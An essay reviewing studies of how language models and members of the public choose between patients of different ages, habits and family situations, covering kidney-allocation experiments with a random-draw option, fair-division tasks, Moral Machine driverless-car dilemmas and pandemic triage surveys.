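Nearly all the experiments have made the model favour one patient, so a model with only a slight preference may pick the same patient every time. A hospital could instead draw lots. A model that would draw lots between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old follows a different principle from one that would pick the 30-year-old, even if both pick the 30-year-old when forced to choose. Two studies of kidney patients gave models the option of choosing at random. The models almost never used it in the first study but used it most of the time in the second.

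### The coin in the kidney experiment

Dickerson and colleagues repeated their first experiment, in which the patients differ in age, drinking and number of children, but added "Flip a coin" as a third option. The nine models hardly ever chose it. People chose it much more often, and at a similar rate across pairs of patients. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but far less often than people did.

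Some pairs of patients differed only in age, and others only in number of children. These models therefore kept their preferences about both when they no longer had to pick a patient.

The researchers also tried replacing the coin with other ways of not choosing: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of them, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

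There were a few exceptions when the models had no memory of earlier questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two of the pairs that differ only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one. Drinking is the only one of the three facts for which people commonly blame a patient. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also flipped the coin almost every time at temperature 2, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish, so this is weak evidence about their values.

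The researchers fine-tuned four open models, none of which had previously chosen to flip a coin, on 3,960 decisions by people who had that option. Afterwards, the models flipped the coin in a substantial share of their answers. However, over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people disagree about which pairs are toss-ups and the models didn't know whose answer they were predicting.

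### Blaming a patient and drawing lots anyway

In August 2026, three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce) published a seemingly opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

In the first part, Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, and Patient A has received the kidney because of it. The models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.42 that people gave in an earlier study.

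In the second part, people and models chose who should get the kidney, and the options were A, B or "Decide Randomly". Here B has given up the habit and is unlikely to relapse, and B's doctor expects the same recovery and life expectancy for B as for A. Among people, 68% chose A, 3% chose B and 29% chose "Decide Randomly". The models chose "Decide Randomly" in 83% of their answers.

The nearly equal blame ratings, 4.43 and 4.42, come from the first part, where nobody chose a recipient, so they don't show that the models blame patients as much as people do and then ignore that blame when choosing. In the second part, the models blamed B less than people did on average, mainly because they excused patients who could not have known the risk. The fairest comparison uses only the cases in which B knew the risk. People's answers hardly depended on what B knew, so the table gives their average over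 all cases.

| | Models, when B knew the risk | People |
|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the habit (out of 7) | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure (out of 7) | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| It is B's own fault for not getting the kidney (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair (out of 7) | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Chose Patient A | 24% | 68% |

The models' choices still differ from people's when the models rate B about as responsible as people do. The disagreement is over whether that responsibility is a reason to deny B the kidney.

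Two models did not fit the pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4-mini's choices were closest to people's overall, but it gave the kidney to B, the patient with the bad habit, about 20% of the time, while only 3% of people chose B.

Extended reasoning did not bring the models closer to people. Among the seven models tested with and without it, random choices rose from 81.5% to 88% when reasoning was on. Most of the rise came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A in 33% of answers without reasoning and 2% with it. The other five models chose A at most 5% of the time, with or without reasoning.

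Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning or explanations of five configurations. In 279 answers, the model rated B highly responsible but still decided randomly. In 97% of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility but cited fairness or equal treatment as a reason to set it aside. The researchers read this as a considered commitment to fair procedure. The text is consistent with that, but fairness is the obvious justification for a random draw, whatever produced the choice.

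### Why the two results differ

The second study used mostly newer models, but that can't fully explain the change, because Llama 3.3 70B took part in both studies and evidently behaved differently in each. In the first, it never flipped the coin at temperatures of 0 or 2. In the second, the published averages imply that it decided randomly in at least 80% of its answers, because other models account for nearly all the answers that chose a patient. The newer generation may still have contributed. In the test of explanations, the two most capable configurations decided randomly 98% of the time and the three lighter ones 72%.

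The name of the third option matters little. In a rerun, five of the models chose it in 79% of answers when it was called "decide randomly", 78% for "leave it to chance" and 74% for "flip a coin".

They also chose it 59% of the time when it was called "decline to choose". Hosseini and colleagues emphasise the drop, which suggests that promising an equal chance makes the option somewhat more appealing. But the 59% is at least as informative, because declining gives neither patient a chance, and a model guided only by equal chances would have no reason to choose it. Much of the apparent support for a lottery may reflect a tendency to avoid judging between the patients.

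The surrounding questions explain another part of the result. In the main runs, a model made its choice and rated whether deciding by the habit would be unfair in the same reply, and each conversation went through 18 versions of the scenario. When every question came alone in a new conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. This change removed both the fairness question and the earlier scenarios, so we can't tell which mattered more. In the first study, three models instead flipped the coin slightly more often without memory. In both studies, a long conversation seems to have strengthened whichever tendency the model started with.

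Even at 64%, the models in the second study drew lots far more often than those in the first. The most likely remaining explanation is that the patients differed between the studies. In the second study, A and B have the same life expectancy and differ only in B's past habit. They are tied under life-year maximisation, prioritarianism and fair innings, and a lottery is a natural way to break a tie. A has the stronger claim only if blame for the habit weakens B's. In the first study, a younger or more sober patient might have had more years to gain, so maximising life-years could be reason enough to choose one patient over the other.

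A model could therefore follow the same rule in both studies, such as choosing the patient who would gain more and drawing lots when the gains are equal. Random choice in the second study is not evidence that a model would give a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old equal chances.

A version about hip replacements gives this explanation some support. Smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing after hip surgery, so B's habit is a medical reason to prefer A. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose A in 85% of these cases, but decided randomly in every kidney and lung-cancer case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also without reasoning, chose A in 73%, up from 33%. Most of the other models changed little, and the difference across all models was not statistically significant.

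### Putting age in the second study

Hosseini and colleagues did not test age, and say that their findings may not extend to it. A small change to their experiment would settle the question. Researchers would ask the same models to choose between patients of different ages, state the benefit to each patient, and keep the random option. They would ask each question in a new conversation and present the patients in both orders. Unless the table states otherwise, each patient would die soon without treatment and gain ten healthy years with it.

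| Principle | 30 or 60, equal gains | 60 or 90, equal gains | 30 or 60, younger gains twice as much | Same age, one used to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | lottery | lottery | lottery | lottery |
| Life-year maximisation | lottery | lottery | 30 | lottery |
| Fair innings, threshold at 70 | lottery | 60 | lottery | lottery |
| Prioritarianism | 30 | 60 | 30 | lottery |
| Life-years, with a penalty for blame | lottery | lottery | 30 | non-smoker |

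The last column represents the existing study, and it distinguishes only the final row from the others. The first two columns would show whether age matters when it doesn't affect the benefit. The audit by Gandhi and Balas suggested a threshold somewhere after 60, but the model it tested had no option to declare a tie. A model drawing lots in the first column and picking the 60-year-old in the second would be much better evidence for a threshold than those forced choices were.

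Scenarios involving dependents should also include the option to draw lots. If two patients of the same age would benefit equally but one has a young child, a model that counts only the patients' own health should draw lots, while one that also counts the child's loss should choose the parent. Labelling the lottery option "decline to choose" in half the runs would help distinguish a belief in lotteries from a refusal to judge.

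A finer version would let the model set the odds. Gibson and colleagues came close by asking for probabilities, but an answer of 0.55 could express slight confidence that one patient should be treated, rather than a preference for giving that patient a 55% chance. The question would have to state that the hospital will draw lots with exactly the odds the model gives.

Such answers would be informative because most of the principles never recommend uneven odds. If the first patient gets the treatment with probability *p*, the expected gain is

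p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₂

If treatment would give one patient 12 QALYs and another 10, a lottery with even odds yields an expected 11, while treating the first patient for certain yields 12. Any chance for the second patient lowers the expected total, so when the gains differ, a life-year maximiser gives everything to the patient who would gain more. The same holds for the prioritarian scores used earlier, which replace *g* in the formula.

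The exception is a form of prioritarianism that equalizes, as far as possible, the lifetime totals that patients can expect before the draw. If patients aged 30 and 36 would each gain ten years, the younger one gets an 80% chance, because both can then expect to reach 38 (30 + 8 and 36 + 2). Ten years can't close the gap between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, so the younger patient gets the treatment for certain. A model that offered 70-to-30 odds in that case would be following neither form. Its choice might instead reflect the view that the 60-year-old's claim is weaker but still deserves some chance.

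### What people think of lotteries

Many people seem to hold such a view. For *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025) surveyed 301 people between 2020 and 2022 about how to divide the chances of treatment between two patients of different ages. Of those surveyed, 63% favoured the younger patient, 20% favoured the older and 17% preferred equal chances. The researchers conclude that the public would accept weighted lotteries, in which each patient's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If one claim is three times as strong as the other, for example, the chances are 75% and 25%.

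This survey asked about age directly, so it is better evidence of people's views on age than the study of blame, in which 29% chose a random draw. It suggests that a model which always gave patients of different ages equal chances would match only a minority of people's preferences. A model that always chose the younger patient would match the majority, but it would give the older patient no chance of treatment, whereas a weighted lottery would give them some.

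Support is weaker when a lottery is proposed as a general policy. *Lottery or Triage?* used representative samples from several countries to compare attitudes to allocating COVID-19 vaccines by lottery or by expert committee. Agreement with the lottery was fairly low overall and varied greatly between countries, but the committee was more popular in every country. Bioethicists have been keener on lotteries than the public was, and health systems have rarely used them to allocate treatments or vaccines.

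Respondents who prefer a committee may also want patients to have fairly equal chances, since they may expect the committee to provide them. *One and done?* describes British surveys in which people put equal access ahead of the greatest total benefit. As long as a treatment worked well enough, they wanted patients to have more equal chances of getting it, with less regard to how much each would gain. People may dislike leaving medical decisions to luck and still object when a patient with a slightly worse outlook has no chance at all.

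### Equal shares of a budget

Some resources can be divided and shared equally without a lottery. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two defensible actions that served different values, such as the patient's health, the patient's wishes, avoiding harm, or justice. When justice was one of the two, the models chose it more often than any other value, from 57% of the time (Qwen3-14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B).

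The researchers divided justice into four kinds. When most of the models chose justice, they favored equality more often than need, disadvantage or overall benefit, which the researchers describe as a preference for equal distribution. But their definition of equality is about whether an expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, can be justified when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget.

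A model that turns down an expensive therapy may be sharing money equally, or it may be maximising life-years by saving the money for treatments that produce more health. The cases don't show which principle it is following. A clearer test would make the expensive therapy the best value for money, so that equal spending would mean refusing it and maximising life-years would mean funding it.

The setting may have influenced the answers too. A committee was making the decision in about 91% of the cases where justice was an option, and committees normally have to think about budgets. Zhao and colleagues found that the models' choices were much more strongly associated with who was deciding than with the patient's age. They had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether people would have been less concerned with the budget.

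### Dividing objects fairly

When asked to divide objects between people, models have tended to favour total welfare over equality. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, how much each person valued each object and asked for a fair division. They scored the results on two measures. The first is total welfare, the sum of what everyone's objects are worth to them, as a share of the highest possible sum. The second is freedom from envy "up to one good", which requires that nobody would prefer another person's objects to their own if one object were removed from the other person's pile.

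Suppose one person values each of four objects at 10 and another values each at 6. Giving everything to the first person produces the highest total, 40. The second person then has nothing and would value the first person's pile at 18 even with one object removed, so the envy score is zero. Giving each person two objects produces a total of 32, or 80% of the maximum, and neither person envies the other.

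| Chooser | Total welfare | Freedom from envy up to one good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Standard fair-division algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm maximises the product of people's totals, so a division that leaves somebody with almost nothing scores low. The models did six to eight points better than the algorithm on welfare and at least 64 points worse on envy. The results changed little whether the objects were unnamed, heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams in a company.

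The models may have favoured a high total because it is easier to find. It takes one comparison per object, whereas avoiding envy requires comparing whole piles, and the instructions told the models to answer without showing reasoning. But when Cookson and colleagues presented the envy condition as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness, GPT-4o and Gemini stopped sacrificing it as the conflict with total welfare grew, though Claude still favoured the total. GPT-4o and Gemini could evidently pursue the condition to some extent, and had aimed at something else because of the word "fair".

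This preference for the total resembles life-year maximisation and fits the weight that models gave to years gained in the third kidney experiment. But when there were exactly as many objects as people, the models tended to give each person one, even when another division had a higher total.

A single kidney can't be divided this way. The envy measure doesn't help either, because removing one object from the recipient's pile leaves nothing to envy, so giving the kidney to either patient earns a perfect score. The two patients can only be given equal chances of receiving the kidney, and none of these fair-division tasks let a model assign chances.

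## Young and old in driverless-car dilemmas

The largest collection of human choices between young and old concerns traffic accidents. In June 2016, researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes. Visitors decided whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

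Two of the 13 accidents in each session tested age. In those two, the groups were the same size, and each person in the younger group was matched with an older person of the same sex, such as a boy with a man or a man with an elderly man. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

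The younger group's chance of survival was 0.49 higher than the older group's. The two chances add up to 1 because one of the groups always survives, so players must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones were as strong.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their players' choices and found three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern cluster of Latin America and places with French influence. It was also weaker in countries with collectivist cultures, which put more emphasis on respect for older people. Players' own characteristics mattered less, and older players also favoured the young.

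### What the age effect measures

The figure of 0.49 is an average marginal component effect, which is the change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the attribute makes no difference on average.

Suppose someone always saves pedestrians over passengers, and saves the younger group when both groups are pedestrians. Suppose also that 200 of 300 age dilemmas set pedestrians against passengers, and the young are the pedestrians in half of those. The young then survive in 100 of those 200 dilemmas and in all of the remaining 100. Overall, the young survive in 200 of the 300 dilemmas and the old in 100, so the age effect is 0.67 − 0.33, or about 0.33. This is smaller than the age effect for the Moral Machine's players, even though this person would always choose the younger of two otherwise identical groups.

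The pooled effect also doesn't show whether most players favour the young. An effect of 0.49 would appear if every player spared the young about three times in four, but also if 49% always spared the young and 51% ignored age.

### Which principles fit the human choices

As with the kidney patients, a preference for the young fits life-year maximisation, prioritarianism and graded fair innings, since a child usually has more years left than an adult. But if an eight-year-old had ten years left and a 35-year-old had fifteen, life-year maximisation would spare the adult, while graded fair innings and the square-root form of prioritarianism would spare the child. The Moral Machine never presented such a case, because its characters were drawings with no medical history.

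In dilemmas that the software generated entirely at random, a lone girl's chance of survival was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's. Among single characters, a baby in a stroller was the most likely to survive, and only dogs, criminals and cats were less likely to survive than the elderly man and woman. Young characters therefore gained priority, in Davies's terms, while elderly ones lost it.

A fair-innings threshold at 70 doesn't predict this order, because it treats a child and a 40-year-old alike. The complete lives system doesn't predict it either, since it ranks infants below young adults. But these figures also combine different players' answers, so a mix of people with different thresholds could produce the same gradual decline.

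### Language models in the same dilemmas

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, converted the pictured dilemmas to text and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Two larger comparisons followed in 2024. Newer models have replaced nearly all the models they tested, so their results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much the method affects the results.

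*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) used 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages. Llama 2 refused to answer any of them. Seven models gave enough usable answers to analyse, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. All of these except the smaller Llama 3 seemed to ignore whether a character was young or elderly.

Other results from the larger Llama 3, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), give reason to doubt this apparent indifference to age. The model tended to save pets over humans, smaller groups over larger ones, low-status people over high-status people, and passengers over pedestrians, all the reverse of human preferences. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested the same model in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* and found that it saved humans and larger groups, as people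 do.

Vida and colleagues told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose one of two scenarios, whereas Takemoto's instructions, which Ahmad and Takemoto reused, asked which case was better for autonomous driving. A model that read the first instruction as "choose whom to save" would name the wrong outcome every time. Four preferences reversed at once would be consistent with this misreading, but nobody has tested the explanation. If it is right, a model that misread only some of the dilemmas could prefer the young but show no preference on average.

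Ahmad and Takemoto compared 52 models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. The later versions of GPT-3.5 spared the younger and older groups about equally (an age effect of about 0), while the GPT-4o models spared the younger group roughly 60% of the time (an age effect of about 0.2).

In the kidney experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o chose the younger patient every time when only age differed. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o gave far more weight than people did to whether someone was a pedestrian (an effect above 0.5, against 0.1 for people) and whether they were crossing legally (about 0.8, against 0.4). Age therefore decided few of its choices, as in the worked example above. An age effect of 0.2 could come from a model that gives age little weight or from one that always uses it to break ties.

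A model's age preference can also depend on who it is told to be. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 personas from seven pairs of opposites, with instructions such as "You are a progressive person". Among the Moral Machine's human players, every corresponding group prefers to save the young. Any persona tended to move GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 towards saving the old. GPT-4o's choices changed less, except that political personas changed how it treated social status.

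The evidence for Llama 2 is limited, because it gave a clear answer to only 7% of dilemmas when given a conservative persona and 6% when given a very religious one. But a shift in the same direction for opposite personas is more likely to come from the added instruction than from what the model has learned about how those groups view age.

### How a small overall distance can hide a wrong age effect

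Most of these studies sum up a model in one number, its distance from people across all nine attributes:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here *m* is the model's effect for an attribute and *h* is the human effect. A model that matched people exactly on eight attributes but ignored age would have a distance of 0.49. All 52 models that Ahmad and Takemoto tested were farther from people than that. The closest, a version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6.

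The table shows the age effect next to the overall distance. The second and last rows are calculated, and the last uses the rounded human effects that Ahmad and Takemoto report.

| Chooser | Age effect | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.49 | 0 |
| Matches people except for ignoring age | 0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5, later versions | about 0 | 0.7–0.9 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.2 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1.1–1.2 |

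GPT-3.5's preferences are closer to people's overall than GPT-4o's are, although GPT-4o is closer on age. Age accounts for only about a tenth of GPT-4o's squared distance from human preferences. The rest comes from other factors, such as favouring people who cross legally about twice as strongly as humans do.

Comparison with a coin toss also shows that some of the scores mean little. Claude 3 Opus had a distance of 1.2, no better than chance. Vida and colleagues found the same problem with a similar measure of error. Three of their models chose more or less at random but scored between 0.32 and 0.34, close to the best model's 0.30 and much better than the larger Llama 3's 0.67.

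Even the overall distance is not very stable. Kim and colleagues used Takemoto's method of generating dilemmas and tested a version of GPT-3.5 that Ahmad and Takemoto had also tested. They measured a distance of 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for GPT-4o, which reverses the order Ahmad and Takemoto found.

The most recent of these studies, Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), used the same measure to test 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Each was given 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. Larger models were closer to the human average. Distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. Release date made no difference after controlling for size,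 though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

The article analyses only the total and leaves the nine separate effects to an online table, so the trend doesn't show that larger models treat age more as people do. A model that ignores age and has a distance of 1.0 could improve to 0.79 by correcting only its other errors. On the same trend, it would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach 0.49, and only improvement beyond that would require a change in how it treats age.

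Takemoto acknowledges that no one has shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgement in practice. The human average in the comparison also comes mainly from Western players, and a model that matched it exactly would favour the young more strongly than the Eastern cluster does and less strongly than the Southern cluster does.

### Did the players want cars to favour the young?

The Moral Machine's players were volunteers, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues checked whether this mattered by reweighting the American players to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. The large effects, including the preference for sparing the young, hardly changed. They point out that the check assumes, for example, that the older women who played resemble those who did not. They also had census data only for the United States.

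The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty. In each one, it is certain who is in each group and who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. It is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the results to medicine, because a treatment has some probability of working and that probability often falls with age. A player's choice to spare a child over an old man doesn't show what they would do if the child were less likely to survive.

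The hardest objection to answer is that Moral Machine players could not ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. Some had to say which group a driverless car should kill, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. Others could also say that the car should treat both groups' lives equally, and about 80% of them chose that option when the groups were children and elderly people.

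In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad's team objected to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned the car killing somebody, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The team argued that the third option could just as accurately have been worded to have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, though large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and social status.

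The reply also contained new data from 585,531 players who, after their 13 dilemmas, had used sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. For social status, the most common answer was equality, even though the same players' choices had favoured high-status characters. Most answers on age still leaned well towards the young. Players could evidently use the sliders to express a wish for equality, but they expressed much less of it for age than Bigman and Gray had found.

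Neither method is conclusive. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's own choices, which may have kept people near it, although the result also held among those who moved the age slider. The slider data also came from volunteers, unlike the data from Bigman and Gray's main survey. The questions differed too, and a person might save the child in a particular crash but still object to software that ranks everyone by age. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view in 2017, when it proposed banning any distinction by age or other personal features.

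The tests on language models have the same limitation, because they required a model to choose one of the two outcomes and counted a refusal as invalid. A model with an age effect of 0.49 would match the players' forced choices, but it might differ from most of the people Bigman and Gray surveyed, who preferred equal treatment when that was an option.

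## What the public says about age and dependents

Most of the people Bigman and Gray surveyed wanted driverless cars to treat young and old equally. People choosing between hospital patients have been less inclined to ignore age. In the British survey *Which factors should be included in triage?*, 763 people imagined they were intensive-care doctors with two COVID-19 patients and one ventilator. They could give it to either patient or toss a coin. The survey ran from 29 May to 22 June 2020, and the respondents matched the UK population on age, gender, income, education and employment.

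### Age when both patients would gain the same

In four pairs, the patients differed only in age and had the same stated chance of survival and life expectancy. Between 71% and 79% of respondents chose the younger patient when the ages were 82 and 55, 82 and 66, or 71 and 55. When the ages were 72 and 71, 65% chose to toss a coin.

This is good evidence that people favour the young even when the years gained are equal, since someone who wanted only to maximise life-years would have had no preference in any of the four pairs. The researchers conclude that the public would support a "broadly utilitarian approach" to triage. The choices about age do not fit that description, but several of their other results do. For example, 78% to 83% chose the patient with the longer life expectancy, unless the difference was only a year.

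Some respondents may have doubted the statement that an 82-year-old could live as many more years as a 55-year-old. But at least some took it seriously, because a larger share chose the younger patient when the question said the older one was less likely to survive.

Fair innings with a threshold at 70 predicts the most common answer to all four pairs. It puts the younger patient first in the three pairs with one patient on each side of 70, and it leaves the 72-year-old and the 71-year-old tied. Prioritarianism makes nearly the same predictions, since it gives the 71-year-old only a tiny advantage over the 72-year-old. The survey had no pair, such as 30 and 60, that could distinguish the two principles. A threshold at 75 fits less well because it would leave the 71-year-old and the 55-year-old tied, while at least 71% of people chose the 55-year-old.

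Frailty sometimes outweighed age. Given a choice between a 66-year-old and a less frail 82-year-old, 44% of respondents chose the older patient and 31% the younger.

### Rating age instead of choosing

Results from two other British surveys that year look quite different. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 525 people in June 2020 to list facts about patients that a doctor should consider and facts that would be wrong to consider. Age was the most common answer to the first question, at 81%, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Another 19% listed it as wrong to consider.

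Most of those who listed age did so for medical reasons, not because of fair innings. Of their explanations, 64% were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery, and only 7% were explicitly about something else, such as a patient's past contribution to society.

In November and December 2020, a new group of 505 people rated 30 facts from −3 (counts strongly against the patient) to +3 (counts strongly in favour). Being older than the other patient scored +0.47 on average, and only 21% counted it against the patient. Taken at face value, these ratings mean the public slightly favours older patients.

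The other ratings cast doubt on that reading. Of the 30 averages, 25 were positive, including those for being physically fit (+0.63) and for being frail (+0.41). Respondents seem reluctant to count anything against a patient. Nobody rated being *younger* than the other patient, which might have scored even higher. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about disability, noting that people who gave a neutral rating might still pick the non-disabled patient if they had to choose.

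Some people may also have prioritised whoever is worst off now, a view on which an older patient's greater vulnerability would be a reason to help. The highest rating, +2.02, went to patients who would die very soon without a ventilator, and 28% of respondents counted a low chance of survival in a patient's favour.

### Dividing ventilators among age groups

The British age pairs included nobody under 55. *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* (Huseynov, Palma and Nayga, 2020) covered all ages. On 6 April 2020, the researchers asked 586 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide 100 ventilators among 1,000 patients with similarly severe symptoms. The patients fell into ten age groups, from under 10 to 90 or older, and an equal division would have given each group ten ventilators. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants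 that government officials would see the overall results.

On average, respondents gave extra ventilators to the groups under 40 and fewer to those over 60. They favoured children under 10 the most. They gave their own age group about ten. Even respondents over 60 favoured patients under 20.

The question left out prognosis, so respondents could have assumed that children would gain the most years. But if the age groups were the same size, someone trying only to maximise life-years would have given all 100 ventilators to the youngest group. The averages lie between that and an equal division. Each respondent may have compromised, or some may have divided the ventilators equally while others gave most of them to the young.

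In Iran, people distinguished less among patients under 60. For *Public Opinion on Priorities Toward Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*, Abbasi-Kangevari, Arshi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,043 people recruited through social networks between May and August 2020. The respondents, whose average age was 31, rated the priority of various kinds of patients from −2 (very low) to +2 (very high).

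| Patient's age | Average priority | Low or very low | Equal | High or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.7 | 6% | 43% | 52% |
| 41–60 | 0.6 | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| 61–80 | 0.1 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Over 80 | −0.4 | 51% | 26% | 23% |

The Iranian respondents' priority ratings hardly change with patient age before 60 and then drop. Gandhi and Balas found roughly the same pattern in gpt-5-chat-latest, but they told the model that all patients would benefit equally, and the Iranian respondents were not told this. Some respondents could therefore have given patients over 80 lower priority because they expected them to die even with a ventilator, not because they cared about age itself.

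### How many 60-year-olds equal one 20-year-old?

None of the pandemic surveys measured how much people would give up to save a younger patient, but an older American study did. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked people by telephone to choose between two medical programmes of equal cost. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the other would save some number of people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. After the first answer, the interviewer made the rejected programme more attractive, or the chosen one less so, and asked again.

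Researchers put these questions to a national sample of 1,000 households in autumn 1991, replacing the 20-year-olds with 40-year-olds in some interviews. That spring, half of the respondents to a survey of 564 Washington-area households had compared 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds.

The median respondent valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving eight 60-year-olds (the article's abstract says seven), one 30-year-old as much as eleven 60-year-olds, and one 40-year-old as much as seven. The table compares two of these figures with the ratios each principle implies. It assumes full health and about 60 years left at age 20, 38 at age 40 and 20 at age 60, in line with the figures Cropper and colleagues used.

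| Rule | 60-year-olds worth one 20-year-old | 60-year-olds worth one 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Life-year maximisation | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Prioritarian, square root | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Prioritarian, logarithm | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Prioritarian, −1/x | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Median respondent | 8 | 7 |

People gave the young more weight than their extra years would justify. Prioritarianism explains only part of this. Its most sharply curved function comes close for 20-year-olds, but it predicts that one 40-year-old is worth about three 60-year-olds, while respondents put the figure at seven. Respondents valued 20- and 40-year-olds almost equally, and both far more than 60-year-olds, as though there were a threshold somewhere between 40 and 60.

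A strict threshold would also explain why some people never switched. About 40% preferred saving 200 younger people to saving 6,000 people aged 60, whether the younger people were 20 or 40. These respondents may have had a rule of saving the younger group regardless of how many older people they could save instead, or they may have paid little attention to the numbers, a common problem with questions about large groups.

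Cropper and colleagues suggest that another reason to favour people of about 30 is that they may be raising children. If respondents were thinking of those children, their apparent preference for this age group is partly a preference for people with dependents. The questions did not mention families, so we can't tell from the answers how much of the preference is about dependents.

### Do children or young adults come first?

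Cropper and colleagues estimated that people most want to save 28-year-olds. The estimate comes from fitting this formula to the answers:

weight at a given age = age^(ω − 1) × exp(−ψ × age^ω)

The weight rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at [(ω − 1)/(ψω)]^(1/ω), which is 28 years with the fitted values ω = 2.6 and ψ = 0.000104.

This is weak evidence against giving priority to children. Nobody answered a question about anyone under 20, and the formula gives a newborn a weight of zero whatever the data. The peak near 30 also depends on the high figure for 30-year-olds, which came from a different survey than the figures for 20 and 40. Graduates and men gave the young more weight than other respondents did, so a difference between the two samples could have produced some or all of the peak.

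When Huseynov and colleagues did include children, the under-10s came first. The complete lives system puts young adults ahead of children, so this result counts against it, at least as a description of public opinion. The result doesn't settle the dispute about infants, because the youngest group combined newborns with nine-year-olds.

The wider literature is mixed. According to *Methodological challenges surrounding QALY estimation for paediatric economic evaluation*, some surveys find that priority first rises and then falls with age, as in the formula above. Studies of what people actually spend to reduce risks find a higher value for children, but most of that spending is by parents on their own families, so it is weak evidence of how a health service should treat other people's children.

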